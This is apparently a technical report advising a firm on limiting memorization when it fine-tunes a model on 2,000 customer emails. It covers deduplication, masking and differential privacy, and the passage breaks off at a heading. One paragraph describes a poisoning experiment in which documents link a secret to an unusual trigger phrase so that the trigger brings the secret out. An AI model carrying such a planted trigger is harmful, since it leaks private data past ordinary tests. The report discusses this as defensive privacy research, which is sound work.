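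When Noor and colleagues varied the number of copies in fine-tuning data, recovery of private values rose steeply with repetition. The email-rewriting experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* showed that repetition matters much less when the model can read the text in its prompt, so the firm should clean the replies first. These experiments inserted artificial records rather than deduplicating a real collection of a few thousand documents and comparing models trained on both versions, so the size of the benefit for the firm is uncertain.

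### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method finds identical emails. A program computes a hash for each email, a short number that depends on the whole text, and keeps one email per hash. This misses copies that differ even slightly. Lee and colleagues found copies of one news article that differed only in whether they opened with a place name or the name of a news agency. The firm should therefore strip headers, dates and extra spaces before comparing emails.

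Hashing whole emails can't find the recurring paragraph, because the text around it differs in each of the 40 emails. Lee and colleagues find such passages with a suffix array, which lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. For "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs twice begins two neighbouring entries, as "ana" does here. The program joins all the emails into one text, sorts its endings and looks for neighbouring entries that share at least their first 50 tokens.

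Lee and colleagues searched web data for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. That minimum would miss a repeated 45-token disclaimer. The firm's emails contain only 400,000 tokens, so the firm can search for repeats of 20 tokens or more and have someone read the list.

Deleting 39 of the 40 copies would cut the number of times the model trains on the recurring paragraph over five epochs from 200 to 5. But deleting text from the middle of an email can leave the rest making no sense, and the model may learn to leave out a notice that customers need. If the paragraph is a standard notice, the firm can replace all 40 copies with a short marker and have its mail software insert the notice after the model has written the reply.

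### Near-copies

Two replies written from one template may have no 50-token passage in common, because a name or date interrupts the shared text. To find them, a program lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each email and compares the two sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of sequences in both A and B ÷ number in A or B or both

Suppose two emails each contain 180 different sequences and share 150 of them. Together they contain 180 + 180 − 150 = 210 different sequences, so their similarity is 150/210, or 0.71. The usual threshold for a duplicate is 0.8, so the program keeps both emails. They would need to share 160 sequences to reach the threshold.

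The two emails may still be almost identical. Changing one word alters all five sequences that contain it, so changing six words in separate places is enough to alter 30 sequences. In a 184-word email, those six could be a name, a date, an account number, a product, a price and an agent's name. Longer sequences make the measure stricter. SlimPajama, a large pretraining collection, used 13-word sequences, and the same six changes would reduce the similarity to 0.38.

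Comparing every pair of documents is too slow for web data, so Lee and colleagues used MinHash. This method hashes every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest hash equals their Jaccard similarity, so a program can estimate the similarity by repeating this with many hash functions. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hashes in 450 groups of 20, and compared two documents more closely if all 20 hashes matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

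1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The program has an over 99% chance of finding a pair with a similarity of 0.8, about 40% at 0.71, and under 2% at 0.6, so finding the two template emails is partly luck. If it does find them, the closer check would easily identify them as duplicates, since it counts word edits and six edits in 184 words leave 97% of the text unchanged.

The firm doesn't need MinHash because its 2,000 emails form just under two million pairs, few enough for one computer to count the edits between every pair. The firm can then group similar emails, read the groups and keep one or two emails from each.

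### Altered copies still add to memorization

A threshold is only safe if the near-copies below it do little harm. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested this on four small open models. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and randomly chose about half of them to put into a collection of 100 books. Each chosen passage went in once unchanged, along with nine altered versions. After one epoch of training, a membership test measured how strongly each model had memorized the unchanged passage. The researchers compared the result with runs that used between 1 and 10 exact copies, which let them express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one:

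| Change to each copy | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The first two rows cover several models, and the others cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B. The researchers call the effect mosaic memory because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. They also measured near-verbatim extraction with greedy decoding, and altered copies contributed about as much to it as to the membership score.

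*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, measured the effect of near-duplicates in fine-tuning. After one epoch on books, a membership test had an AUROC of 0.90 for passages with ten exact copies, 0.87 when four of the 100 tokens differed in each copy, and 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced changes are enough to hide most copies from a search for 50 matching tokens in a row.

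If the firm's recurring paragraph appeared in 40 versions with 10% of the words changed, the 2026 results suggest they would have about the same effect as 24 exact copies, or 120 passes over five epochs. This assumes that the ratio holds beyond ten copies. A search for exact repeats might not remove any of the 40 versions.

Shared words mattered more than shared meaning in these experiments. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised the effect only from 0.54 to 0.65. But *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of pretraining, found that duplicates in meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Paraphrased replies may therefore have a larger effect on the firm's 8-billion-weight model than on the models Shilov and colleagues tested. The firm should treat near-copies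 as copies and set its threshold well below 0.8.

### Signatures, templates and quoted replies

Personal data repeats in ways that a standard search can miss. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates on the web were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places, products and dates. The firm's template replies have the same form. The model memorizes mostly their shared wording, which is usually harmless, but that wording also provides a fixed lead-in to each customer's details.

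Email threads are a bigger problem, since each reply may quote the whole conversation. If five emails in the dataset include the same customer message with an account number, the model trains on that number 25 times over five epochs instead of 5. Jaccard similarity is a poor way to find these copies. If a message with 60 five-word sequences appears in full inside a reply with 240, the similarity is only 60/240, or 0.25. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter email gives 1, which shows that the reply contains the whole message. The firm should delete quoted history from every email before it looks for other duplicates.

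The cleaning step should also delete signatures. If five agents wrote the 2,000 replies, each agent's name and phone number appears about 400 times on average. The mail software can add signatures later.

An account number is too short for any of these searches to detect, so emails from customers who write often need a separate check. The firm can list every account number, phone number and email address and count the emails that contain each one. If a value appears in several replies, the firm can drop some of those replies or mask the value.

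### Masking names and numbers

Masking replaces a personal detail with a placeholder, such as "ACCOUNT NUMBER", and software fills in the correct value when the model writes a reply. A simple pattern finds most six-digit numbers but misses those written with spaces or in words. Names need a trained recognizer, and even one that finds 95% of 2,000 names would leave 100 in the data. A name recognizer also won't flag "the only dentist in the village", although the phrase may identify a customer. Shilov and colleagues say that what counts as personal depends on context, and that models trained on masked text remain vulnerable to privacy attacks.

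The firm has to mask account numbers in both the customer's message and the reply. If it masks only the messages, the model can no longer copy the numbers from the prompt and could memorize more of them than it would with no masking at all.

Masking some people's details can also change what the model outputs about others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted once each. They saved the model at intervals and prompted each version with 25,000 short pieces of web text. In 177 cases, the model began to output an address only after further training on other text. When they removed text containing similar names and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 of these cases disappeared.

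They also found that adding personal details could increase the extraction of other people's details by up to about 7.5 times, and that removing some people's details could expose those of others. If a customer asks the firm to delete their emails, the firm should retrain the model and then retest every remaining email.

### Predicting which records the model will copy

Duplicate searches find repeated text, but they don't show which records a model will actually reproduce. Borkar and colleagues tried to predict this before training in the 2026 paper that measured the 4.6% rate for Enron emails. For the same runs, each one epoch on a million sequences from one of six kinds of text, they calculated six features of every sequence, using only the starting model:

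- how far a standard compression program can shrink the text;
- the starting model's perplexity on it, and how much the loss varies between tokens;
- the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly the sequence would change the weights in training;
- how much one training step on the sequence lowers its loss, in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss.

With weights θ, loss L, gradient ∇L and step size η, the absolute drop in loss for a sequence x is

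drop(x) = L(θ; x) − L(θ − η∇L(θ; x); x)

The researchers undo each step before they test the next sequence, so one sequence doesn't affect another.

They trained a classifier on the features and the results of one fine-tuning run, after removing duplicates from the classifier's data so that it couldn't succeed just by spotting repeated text. To test its practical use, they ranked a second million sequences from the same source and checked how many of the memorized ones were in the riskiest 1%. The results for Pythia 1.4B were:

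| Text | Memorized | AUROC of the prediction | Memorized sequences found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chat logs | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% |
| Enron emails | 4.59% | 0.985 | Not tested |

The figure for chat logs is low partly because about 4% of the chat sequences were memorized, so even a perfect ranking could fit only about a quarter of them into the top 1%. The researchers couldn't test the emails this way because their first run had used the whole collection. Predictions for emails were also less accurate with newer models, with an AUROC of 0.892 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.850 for Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers kept the duplicates and added the number of copies as a feature, these scores rose to 0.943 and 0.932.

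Compressibility alone was a weak predictor of memorization, while the loss and gradient features were strong. Ranking sequences by the starting model's perplexity, which needs no earlier fine-tuning run, put 89.1% of the memorized web sequences in the top 1%, but only 39.1% of the mathematical ones. On chat logs, this ranking did as well as the full classifier.

The classifier also worked on data and models it had not seen. When it was trained on one kind of text and tested on another with Pythia, its average AUROC was 0.961 excluding chat logs, on which it scored between 0.765 and 0.849. Across the three model families, the average was 0.924, compared with 0.964 within the same family. A classifier trained on results from a model with 0.5 billion weights predicted what a 14-billion-weight model would memorize, with an AUROC of 0.965 for web pages, 0.909 for code and 0.734 for chat logs.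 The larger model memorized 93% to 95% of what the smaller one did, and much more. Memorization grew fastest with model size for web pages, though this estimate is based on only five sizes.

Even among sequences with a similar starting loss and a similar drop in loss, those the model memorized had text that was repeated more often in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical sequences whose loss fell quickly, the 8-token strings in a memorized sequence occurred elsewhere in that data a median of 4,700 times, compared with 35 for a sequence the model didn't memorize.

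### Removing the riskiest records

Borkar and colleagues then removed the riskiest 1%, 5% or 10% of the sequences and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B again. As a control, they removed a random 10%. These are the shares of sequences memorized:

| Text | All data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 5% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
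| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| Chat logs | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |

Removing the riskiest 10% of records raised perplexity on unseen text of the same kind by at most 1.6% and changed scores on five general benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. Most of the results come from a single run, but three runs on code gave almost the same rates. Removal worked best where copying was already rare. More than half of the copying remained in chat logs, which were the closest match to the firm's emails among the texts tested.

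### From a million sequences to 2,000 emails

The ranking of records is more likely to carry over to a small dataset than the memorization rates are. In the experiments by Borkar and colleagues, each update averaged over at least 1,024 sequences, and the model trained on each sequence once. If the firm uses batches of eight emails, each email has about 128 times as much weight in its update, and the model trains on it five times instead of once. The firm's model could therefore memorize unique emails that a model trained for one epoch would not, and a classifier trained on one-epoch results might miss them.

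Each record removed is also a larger share of a small dataset. In the ranking test on chat logs, Qwen2.5 1.5B had memorized 17.1% of the sequences ranked in the riskiest tenth, and these made up 37.1% of all the sequences it memorized. If the firm had similar results, it would delete 200 emails to prevent the copying of about 34, and most of the copying would remain. No experiment has measured how much these deletions would harm a model trained on so few examples.

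With only 2,000 emails, the firm can skip the prediction. It can fine-tune the model once, run the prefix test on all the emails, then rewrite, mask or remove any that the model reproduces and train again from the starting model. This targets the emails that are at risk under the firm's own settings. The second model needs the same test on all the emails, because it may have memorized different ones.

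The classifier is also unreliable for short secrets. Borkar and colleagues trained it to predict exact copies of 50 tokens, and memorized sequences tended to be ones that were already easy for the starting model to predict. A reply with a random account number may rank as low risk because the number is hard to predict. The classifier had the most trouble recognizing sequences whose loss started high and fell slowly. The firm should mask account numbers in every email, whatever its rank.

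### What cleaning the data leaves behind

Deduplication doesn't protect a record that appears once. Lee and colleagues warn that it can't remove bank passwords or medical records, which they think should never be in training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that their models rarely generated sequences that appeared once in the training data, but they sampled without prompts and from models that hadn't trained on a small dataset for several epochs. In the firm's run, the model still sees a unique account number five times after deduplication, so the earlier estimate of up to 27 recovered numbers out of 300 doesn't change. Only masking, or keeping the digits out of the loss, addresses that risk directly.

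Some duplicates will also survive. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that deduplication is always imperfect in pretraining, because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes can't catch every kind of copy. The firm can search its smaller dataset far more thoroughly, but it still has to decide how similar two emails must be to count as copies. That decision also matters if the firm later trains with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record and so protects a customer less when their details appear in several.

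Cleaning the emails also does not remove anything the model memorized in pretraining, including a standard notice it could already recite before fine-tuning.

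## Train with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of every record on the model, so it also protects details that the firm failed to find and mask, such as an account number that a customer spelled out in words. The noise it adds during training harms the model more when the dataset is small.

### The definition

Training involves chance, so the same emails can produce many different models. DP compares the probabilities of those models for two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

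Pr[the model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model trained on D′ is in S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding one email to the training data can change the probability of getting a model from any given group, such as all those that complete "my account number is" with 482913. At ε = 0.1, the probability with the email is at most 1.11 times the probability without it, plus δ. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

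The term δ allows a small chance that the first limit fails. A method that published each email in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be far below one divided by the number of records. Such a method would have a 63% chance of publishing at least one of the firm's emails at δ = 1/2,000 and a 2% chance at δ = 10⁻⁵.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later use of the model can't weaken the guarantee unless it involves the emails again. The limit therefore holds for every prompt and sampling method. But privacy losses accumulate when the firm uses the same data repeatedly. In the simplest accounting they add up, so two models each trained on the emails at ε = 5 have a combined ε of 10.

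### DP-SGD step by step

Most developers use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), or a version of it built on the Adam optimizer. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, describe the procedure. For each update, the program:

1. draws a random batch, including each of the N emails with probability q = B/N, where B is the average batch size;
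2. computes a separate gradient for each email, whereas ordinary training needs only the average;
3. clips each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length;
4. adds the clipped gradients together, then adds to each weight's total a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC;
5. divides by B and updates the weights.

With a clipping threshold of C = 0.1, a gradient of length 2.5 shrinks by a factor of 25, and one of length 0.08 stays the same. Clipping limits how much each email can influence the update, but it gives no differential privacy guarantee without noise large enough to hide that influence.

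A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, then gives ε from σ, q, δ and the number of updates T. Each update reveals a little more about the emails, so a longer run needs more noise for the same ε. In practice, developers choose ε and δ first and calculate the σ they need. Li and colleagues set δ to 1/(2N), which would be 1/4,000 for the firm. Noor and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times stricter.

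### The limit on recovering a secret

Suppose one email contains an account number, and to an outsider all M possible numbers are equally likely. If the model trains without that email, it holds no information about the number, so one guess is right with probability 1/M, whatever the outsider does with the model. Adding the email can multiply that probability by at most e^ε and then add δ:

chance of recovery ≤ e^ε/M + δ

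For a six-digit number, ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit on an attacker's chance of guessing the number in one try is 148/1,000,000 + 0.00001, or about 0.016%. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove this limit for an attacker who can send any number of prompts and see the model's next-token probabilities. They also show that some private methods reach it, so no lower limit could hold for every private method. With ten guesses, the first term is ten times larger and the limit is about 0.15%.

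Earlier estimates suggested that a tester could recover up to 27 of 300 account numbers after ordinary fine-tuning. With DP at ε = 5, an attacker with one guess per number should recover an average of at most 0.05 account numbers in total, if each number appears in only one email.

That condition matters a great deal. Extra epochs don't change the limit, because the accounting includes them in ε, but ε covers only one record. If k emails contain the same number, the guarantee weakens to kε, and δ grows to

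δₖ = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

These are the results for a six-digit number, one guess and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Emails containing the number | Limit on recovery at ε = 5 | Largest ε that keeps the limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.5 |
| 3 | None | 2.9 |
| 5 | None | 1.5 |
| 10 | None | 0.67 |

With three emails, e¹⁵ is more than three million, so the formula gives a value above 100%. A limit calculated from the noise itself is tighter. For normally distributed noise, Che and colleagues give

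chance of recovery ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) + μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is larger when the noise is weaker. If every update uses all the emails, μ = √T/σ, and k copies of a number multiply μ by k. The values ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ correspond to a μ of about 1.12. The limit is then 0.6% for two emails, 8% for three and 80% for five, so DP still does little for a customer who writes often.

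The limit also depends on how easy the secret is to guess. If every account number starts with "20", the limit for a number in a single email rises to 1.5%. For a surname that an outsider could narrow down to 100 candidates, the simple formula gives no limit at ε = 5. The model might not output the name, but DP can't rule it out.

### Protecting one email or one person

The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as a record. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) defines neighbouring datasets as differing in all the data of one user. Li and colleagues chose the record according to the task, and in their chat data it was one conversation history with its reply. For *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) joined all the texts in each dataset and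 cut the result into 256-token pieces, so their guarantee covers one piece. If the firm did the same with its 200-token emails, nearly four in five would be split across two pieces.

Two models with the same ε can offer different protection, depending on what counts as a record. Treating each email as a record protects a customer who wrote once. But if another customer's account number appears in six emails, an ε of 5 per email gives that customer almost no protection.

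To protect each customer, the program adds up the gradients from all of that customer's emails and clips the total to length C. If 800 customers wrote the 2,000 emails, the number of records falls from 2,000 to 800, and the same ε needs 2.5 times as much noise in the average gradient. A simpler compromise is to keep at most two emails per customer and train at ε = 2.5 per email, which gives each customer an ε of about 5.

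Neither method covers people who appear in other customers' emails. A support agent whose phone number is in 400 signatures has no meaningful protection. DP also doesn't stop the model from memorizing the recurring paragraph, because 40 emails contain it. The model can still learn what many emails have in common, which the firm needs.

### Why a small dataset costs more

The noise that DP-SGD adds to the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B for each weight. For a given ε, δ and number of updates, the required σ is roughly proportional to (B/N) × √T/ε. Substituting this into σC/B cancels the batch size:

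noise per weight ≈ constant × C × √T / (εN)

At the same ε and number of updates, the averaged gradient has about 100 times as much noise with 2,000 records as with 200,000, but the clipped gradients in the average are no larger. Halving ε or quadrupling the number of updates doubles the noise.

Suppose the firm makes ten updates, each using all 2,000 emails, at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The required σ is √10/1.12, or about 2.8, so the noise is about 0.0014C per weight. A rank-4 adapter on the attention layers of an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights. Across all of them, the noise has a length of about 2.4C, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C. The noise would have a length of about 0.024C with 200,000 emails, and about 6C if the firm protected 800 customers instead of 2,000 emails.

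This comparison makes DP look worse than it is, because most of the noise points in directions that barely affect the model's replies, and some of it cancels out over the updates. But the constant assumes large batches. With small batches, σ doesn't fall in proportion to the batch size, so the real noise is higher than the formula gives.

### How developers reduce the cost

Until 2021, training a language model with DP usually gave either a poor model or a guarantee too weak to matter. Li et al. and Yu et al. changed this by starting from a model pretrained on public text and using DP only for fine-tuning.

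Li and colleagues found that much of the loss in quality came from using ordinary training settings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 3 to turn tables of facts into sentences, varying the batch size and learning rate but keeping the number of epochs the same. The best models combined large batches with high learning rates and reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written text) of about 62, compared with about 65 for an older kind of model trained without privacy. Small batches with low learning rates, the usual choice for ordinary fine-tuning, did considerably worse. When they fixed the number of updates instead, larger batches almost always gave a better model. They also recommend a clipping length so small that almost every gradient gets clipped, because the added noise is proportional to the clipping length.

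*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,000 examples as the usual minimum batch size and reports that Google's VaultGemma used batches of about 500,000 in private pretraining. A batch of 1,000 emails would be half the firm's dataset, so the firm may as well use the whole dataset in every update.

Starting from a stronger model also reduces the loss in quality from private training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, an older model for analysing text, to compare pairs of sentences at ε = 6.7. Privacy lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. On another task, turning facts into sentences, it lowered the BLEU score by 5.1 points for GPT-2 Medium and 4.3 for GPT-2 XL. The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion weights. The firm's model is larger, so it should tolerate noise better,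 though this extrapolates well beyond the tested sizes.

Evidence is mixed on whether training fewer weights helps. Yu and colleagues trained less than 1% of the weights, using LoRA and similar methods. They argue that noise in a small adapter disturbs the pretrained model in only a few directions, while noise in every weight can erase what the model learned in pretraining, especially if the private dataset is small. Li and colleagues found that such methods didn't necessarily beat full fine-tuning, and that larger models did better even though they received more total noise.

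*Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) compared full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base with training only its bias terms, a tiny fraction of the weights. On the sentence task, accuracy fell from 85.9% without DP to 82.5% at ε = 3 with full fine-tuning, and from 83.4% to 82.5% with bias-only training. Lowering ε from 8 to 3 reduced accuracy by less than one point with either method.

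Later work favours training fewer weights. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that training a restricted set of weights balances privacy and quality better than training all of them, although private fine-tuning still often reduces quality a lot. Marek and colleagues also found the best balance with LoRA. On a collection of code, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same perplexity of 4.8, but a membership test had an AUROC of 0.60 against the LoRA model and 0.83 against the fully fine-tuned one. With only 2,000 records, the firm has good reason to prefer a small adapter, which also trains faster. Private training of a Pythia model on Enron emails took about 5 minutes with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning.

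The loss of quality varies widely between experiments:

| Task and measure | Model | ε | Without DP | With DP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences, accuracy | RoBERTa-Large | 6.7 | 90.2% | 87.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| Facts to sentences, BLEU | GPT-2 XL | 6.8 | 48.1 | 43.8 | Yu and colleagues |
| Comparing sentences, accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 86.5% | 73.8% | Noor and colleagues |
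| Comparing sentences, accuracy | Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 74.6% | 58.0% | Noor and colleagues |
| Classifying news, accuracy | VaultGemma 1B | 5 | 88.7% | 47.8% | Noor and colleagues |

On the same sentence task, RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4 points and Gemma 2 lost 12.7. The full dataset for that task has about 390,000 examples, but Noor and colleagues used only 20,000 of them, in a mixture of about 83,000. They also kept the batch size at 64 and used the same low learning rate with and without DP, so that only DP would differ between the runs. But those settings did badly in 2021, so the losses they report are probably larger than necessary. The firm should still expect a substantial loss, because its dataset is about 40 times smaller than theirs.

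### What the 2026 benchmark measured

Marek and colleagues tested how much private fine-tuning leaks in practice. They used research models with up to 1.4 billion weights and public pretraining text, so they could compare data that resembled that text with data that didn't. In the main experiments, they adapted a Pythia model with about 1 billion weights to six datasets under three settings: no DP, ε = 8, and ε = 0.1.

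Their strongest membership test assumes an attacker who has similar private data and trains a second model on it in the same way. A weaker test compares the adapted model only with its public starting model. These are the AUROC scores for Enron emails that were not in the pretraining text:

| Method | Weights trained | No DP, strong test | ε = 8, strong test | ε = 8, weaker test | ε = 0.1, strong test |
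|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 1 million | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Output layer | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Without DP, prefix tuning leaked as badly as full fine-tuning in the benchmark, whereas Hou and colleagues found that it left almost no membership signal. The benchmark's version trained 130 times as many weights as LoRA, so a method isn't safe merely because it works through the prompt.

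Leakage was somewhat higher for data that resembled the pretraining text. At ε = 8, the strong test averaged 0.78 on such data and 0.73 on the rest. Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk and that adequate protection requires an ε below 0.1.

Some of the reported scores are too high to come from leakage alone if the training gave the stated protection. Swapping an email the model trained on with one it didn't changes two records, so it can change the probability of any test result by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If p is the average probability that the test ranks the trained email higher, which is the AUROC, then p ≤ e^(2ε) × (1 − p), ignoring δ. At ε = 0.1, p can't exceed 0.55. The LoRA result is within this limit, but full fine-tuning scored 0.66 on the emails and 0.80 on code. The test may have picked up differences between the two groups of text or information from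 the attacker's second model, or the training may have given less protection than stated. In any of these cases, the scores are weak support for requiring ε below 0.1.

That demand would also have removed the benefit of fine-tuning. The models' loss on held-out text shows this for LoRA:

| Dataset | Starting model | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with summaries | 2.747 | 2.313 | 2.462 | 2.761 |
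| German Wikipedia | 2.732 | 2.578 | 2.737 | 2.801 |
| Enron emails | 2.388 | 2.394 | 2.402 | 2.403 |

At ε = 8, the model kept about two thirds of the improvement that fine-tuning without DP gave on chats, but none of the improvement on German text. At ε = 0.1, it was no better than the starting model on chats, German text or emails. Fine-tuning on emails gave no improvement even without DP, presumably because the pretraining text already included similar emails. The researchers chose settings that gave the different methods similar losses, so a run tuned only for quality might have done better.

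Extraction was a smaller problem than membership inference. The researchers put ten random tokens in front of 1% of the training examples and ranked these sequences against 256 unused ones, so exposure could reach about 8 bits. On data that resembled the pretraining text, average exposure after prefix tuning fell from 7.41 bits without DP to 1.63 at ε = 8. With LoRA it fell from 3.03 to 1.54. Chance alone would give an average of 1.44.

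The guarantee from differential privacy (DP) applies only to the fine-tuning set. The benchmark included 505 passages of pretraining text that a related model had memorized, and most adapted models still reproduced more than 460 of them, with or without DP. With prefix tuning at ε = 0.1, the count fell to about 430.

### Why measured leakage is far below the limit

Che and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million weights using differential privacy (DP) at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, with up to eight copies of each canary. They measured how much a score between 0 and 1, based on the model's predictions, rose when a canary was in the training data. Without DP, the rise was 0.007 for one copy, 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. With DP, it was at most 0.006 in all 28 combinations of ε and number of copies, and they could not extract any canary.

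The theory allows far more than this. For a single copy, the most that DP permits the score to rise is approximately

tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.987 at ε = 5. A measured rise near zero is consistent with the limit but hardly tests it. Only eight of the 28 combinations had an ε low enough for the experiment to detect a violation, and none showed one.

Noor and colleagues also found less leakage than the formal guarantee allows. At ε = 5 they recovered nothing, even from values repeated 50 times, although the guarantee gives no limit for a six-digit number that appears three times. Leakage was almost the same at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

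The gap exists partly because the accounting assumes an attacker who knows every other email and sees every noisy update, while a real outsider has at most the finished model. The limit must also hold for the most revealing record possible, such as one whose gradient points in a direction no other record's gradient shares. Ordinary emails have much in common, so their gradients overlap and the influence of any one is harder to detect.

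A high ε also weakens protection against some attacks more than others. At ε = 8, DP allows an almost perfect membership test, because the attacker needs only a yes or no answer. Recovering a six-digit number takes about 20 bits, and DP still limits the chance of recovering one that appears in a single email to 0.3%. The benchmark's warning about ε = 8 therefore matters most when membership itself is sensitive, as it is for a clinic's patients, and less for the firm, where the account numbers matter more.

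Low measured leakage doesn't replace DP's guarantee, because a test covers only the prompts that someone tried. Che and colleagues trained models without DP on documents that linked a secret to an unusual trigger phrase. The trigger brought out the secret in at least 98% of attempts, but the opening of the secret's own document never did, so a prefix test would have found no leakage. The experiment shows what a malicious supplier of training data could do, and ordinary emails are unlikely to contain such a trigger. But DP limits recovery through any prompt, as long as few enough records contain the secret.

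Tests can also suggest leakage where there is none. Che and colleagues generated canaries with a language model, so some were much easier to guess than others. For a model trained at ε = 4, they divided the canaries at 9.09 bits, the point above which DP keeps the chance of recovery below 10% for one guess:

ε × log₂e + log₂(1/0.1) = 5.77 + 3.32 = 9.09

Someone who knew how the canaries had been generated, but never used the trained model, guessed 32.1% of the easy ones and none of the 39 hard ones. Matching a third of the easy canaries would therefore have proved nothing about the model. The firm should instead use random numbers with at least six digits as canaries.

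The weight the firm should give the tests depends on who can use the model. If only the firm's own staff can send it prompts, a clean prefix test on all 2,000 emails is reasonable evidence that they won't see another customer's number by accident, even at ε = 8. If the firm gives the adapter to outsiders, they can inspect its weights and try attacks developed later, so the firm should rely only on the formal limit, calculated for the customer whose details appear in the most emails.

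### A private run on the 2,000 emails

The firm should clean the emails before it calculates ε, because removing each repeated detail strengthens the guarantee for the person it describes. It can then keep at most two emails per customer and treat each customer as one record. Masking still helps with differential privacy, because a masked number can't leak at any value of ε.

It should choose the training settings on other data, such as the public Enron emails, because every trial run on its own emails adds to the total ε. Li and colleagues did something similar when they tuned the settings on one task and reused them on the rest. The earlier method has the same problem if the first run is done without DP. The choice of which emails to remove before retraining would depend on the emails themselves, and the accounting for the second run wouldn't include that choice.

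The evidence supports training with a low-rank LoRA adapter, batches that include every record, a small clipping length and a higher learning rate than the firm would otherwise use. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* raised LoRA's scaling factor from 32 to 512 instead of using a large learning rate. If each customer has only one record, an ε of up to about 8 keeps the chance of recovering a six-digit number below 1%.

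The firm should then prompt the starting model with a short description of the firm's style and compare its replies to held-out messages with the private model's. At this noise level, the private model may well be no better, as happened with German Wikipedia in the benchmark. If so, the firm should use the starting model, which can't leak emails it never trained on.

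## Check whether fine-tuning brings back text from pretraining

Masking, deduplication and differential privacy protect the emails, but not the novels, articles and web pages the model memorized in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model may output more or less of that text.

Several experiments found that a short fine-tuning run made models output far more text from earlier training. Fine-tuning might also make a model output less of that text, because it lowers the loss on the emails, and nothing in that loss rewards the model for keeping older text. The updates may therefore overwrite it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The two effects are compatible, because a passage that a model no longer outputs may still be in its weights.

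### When older text fades

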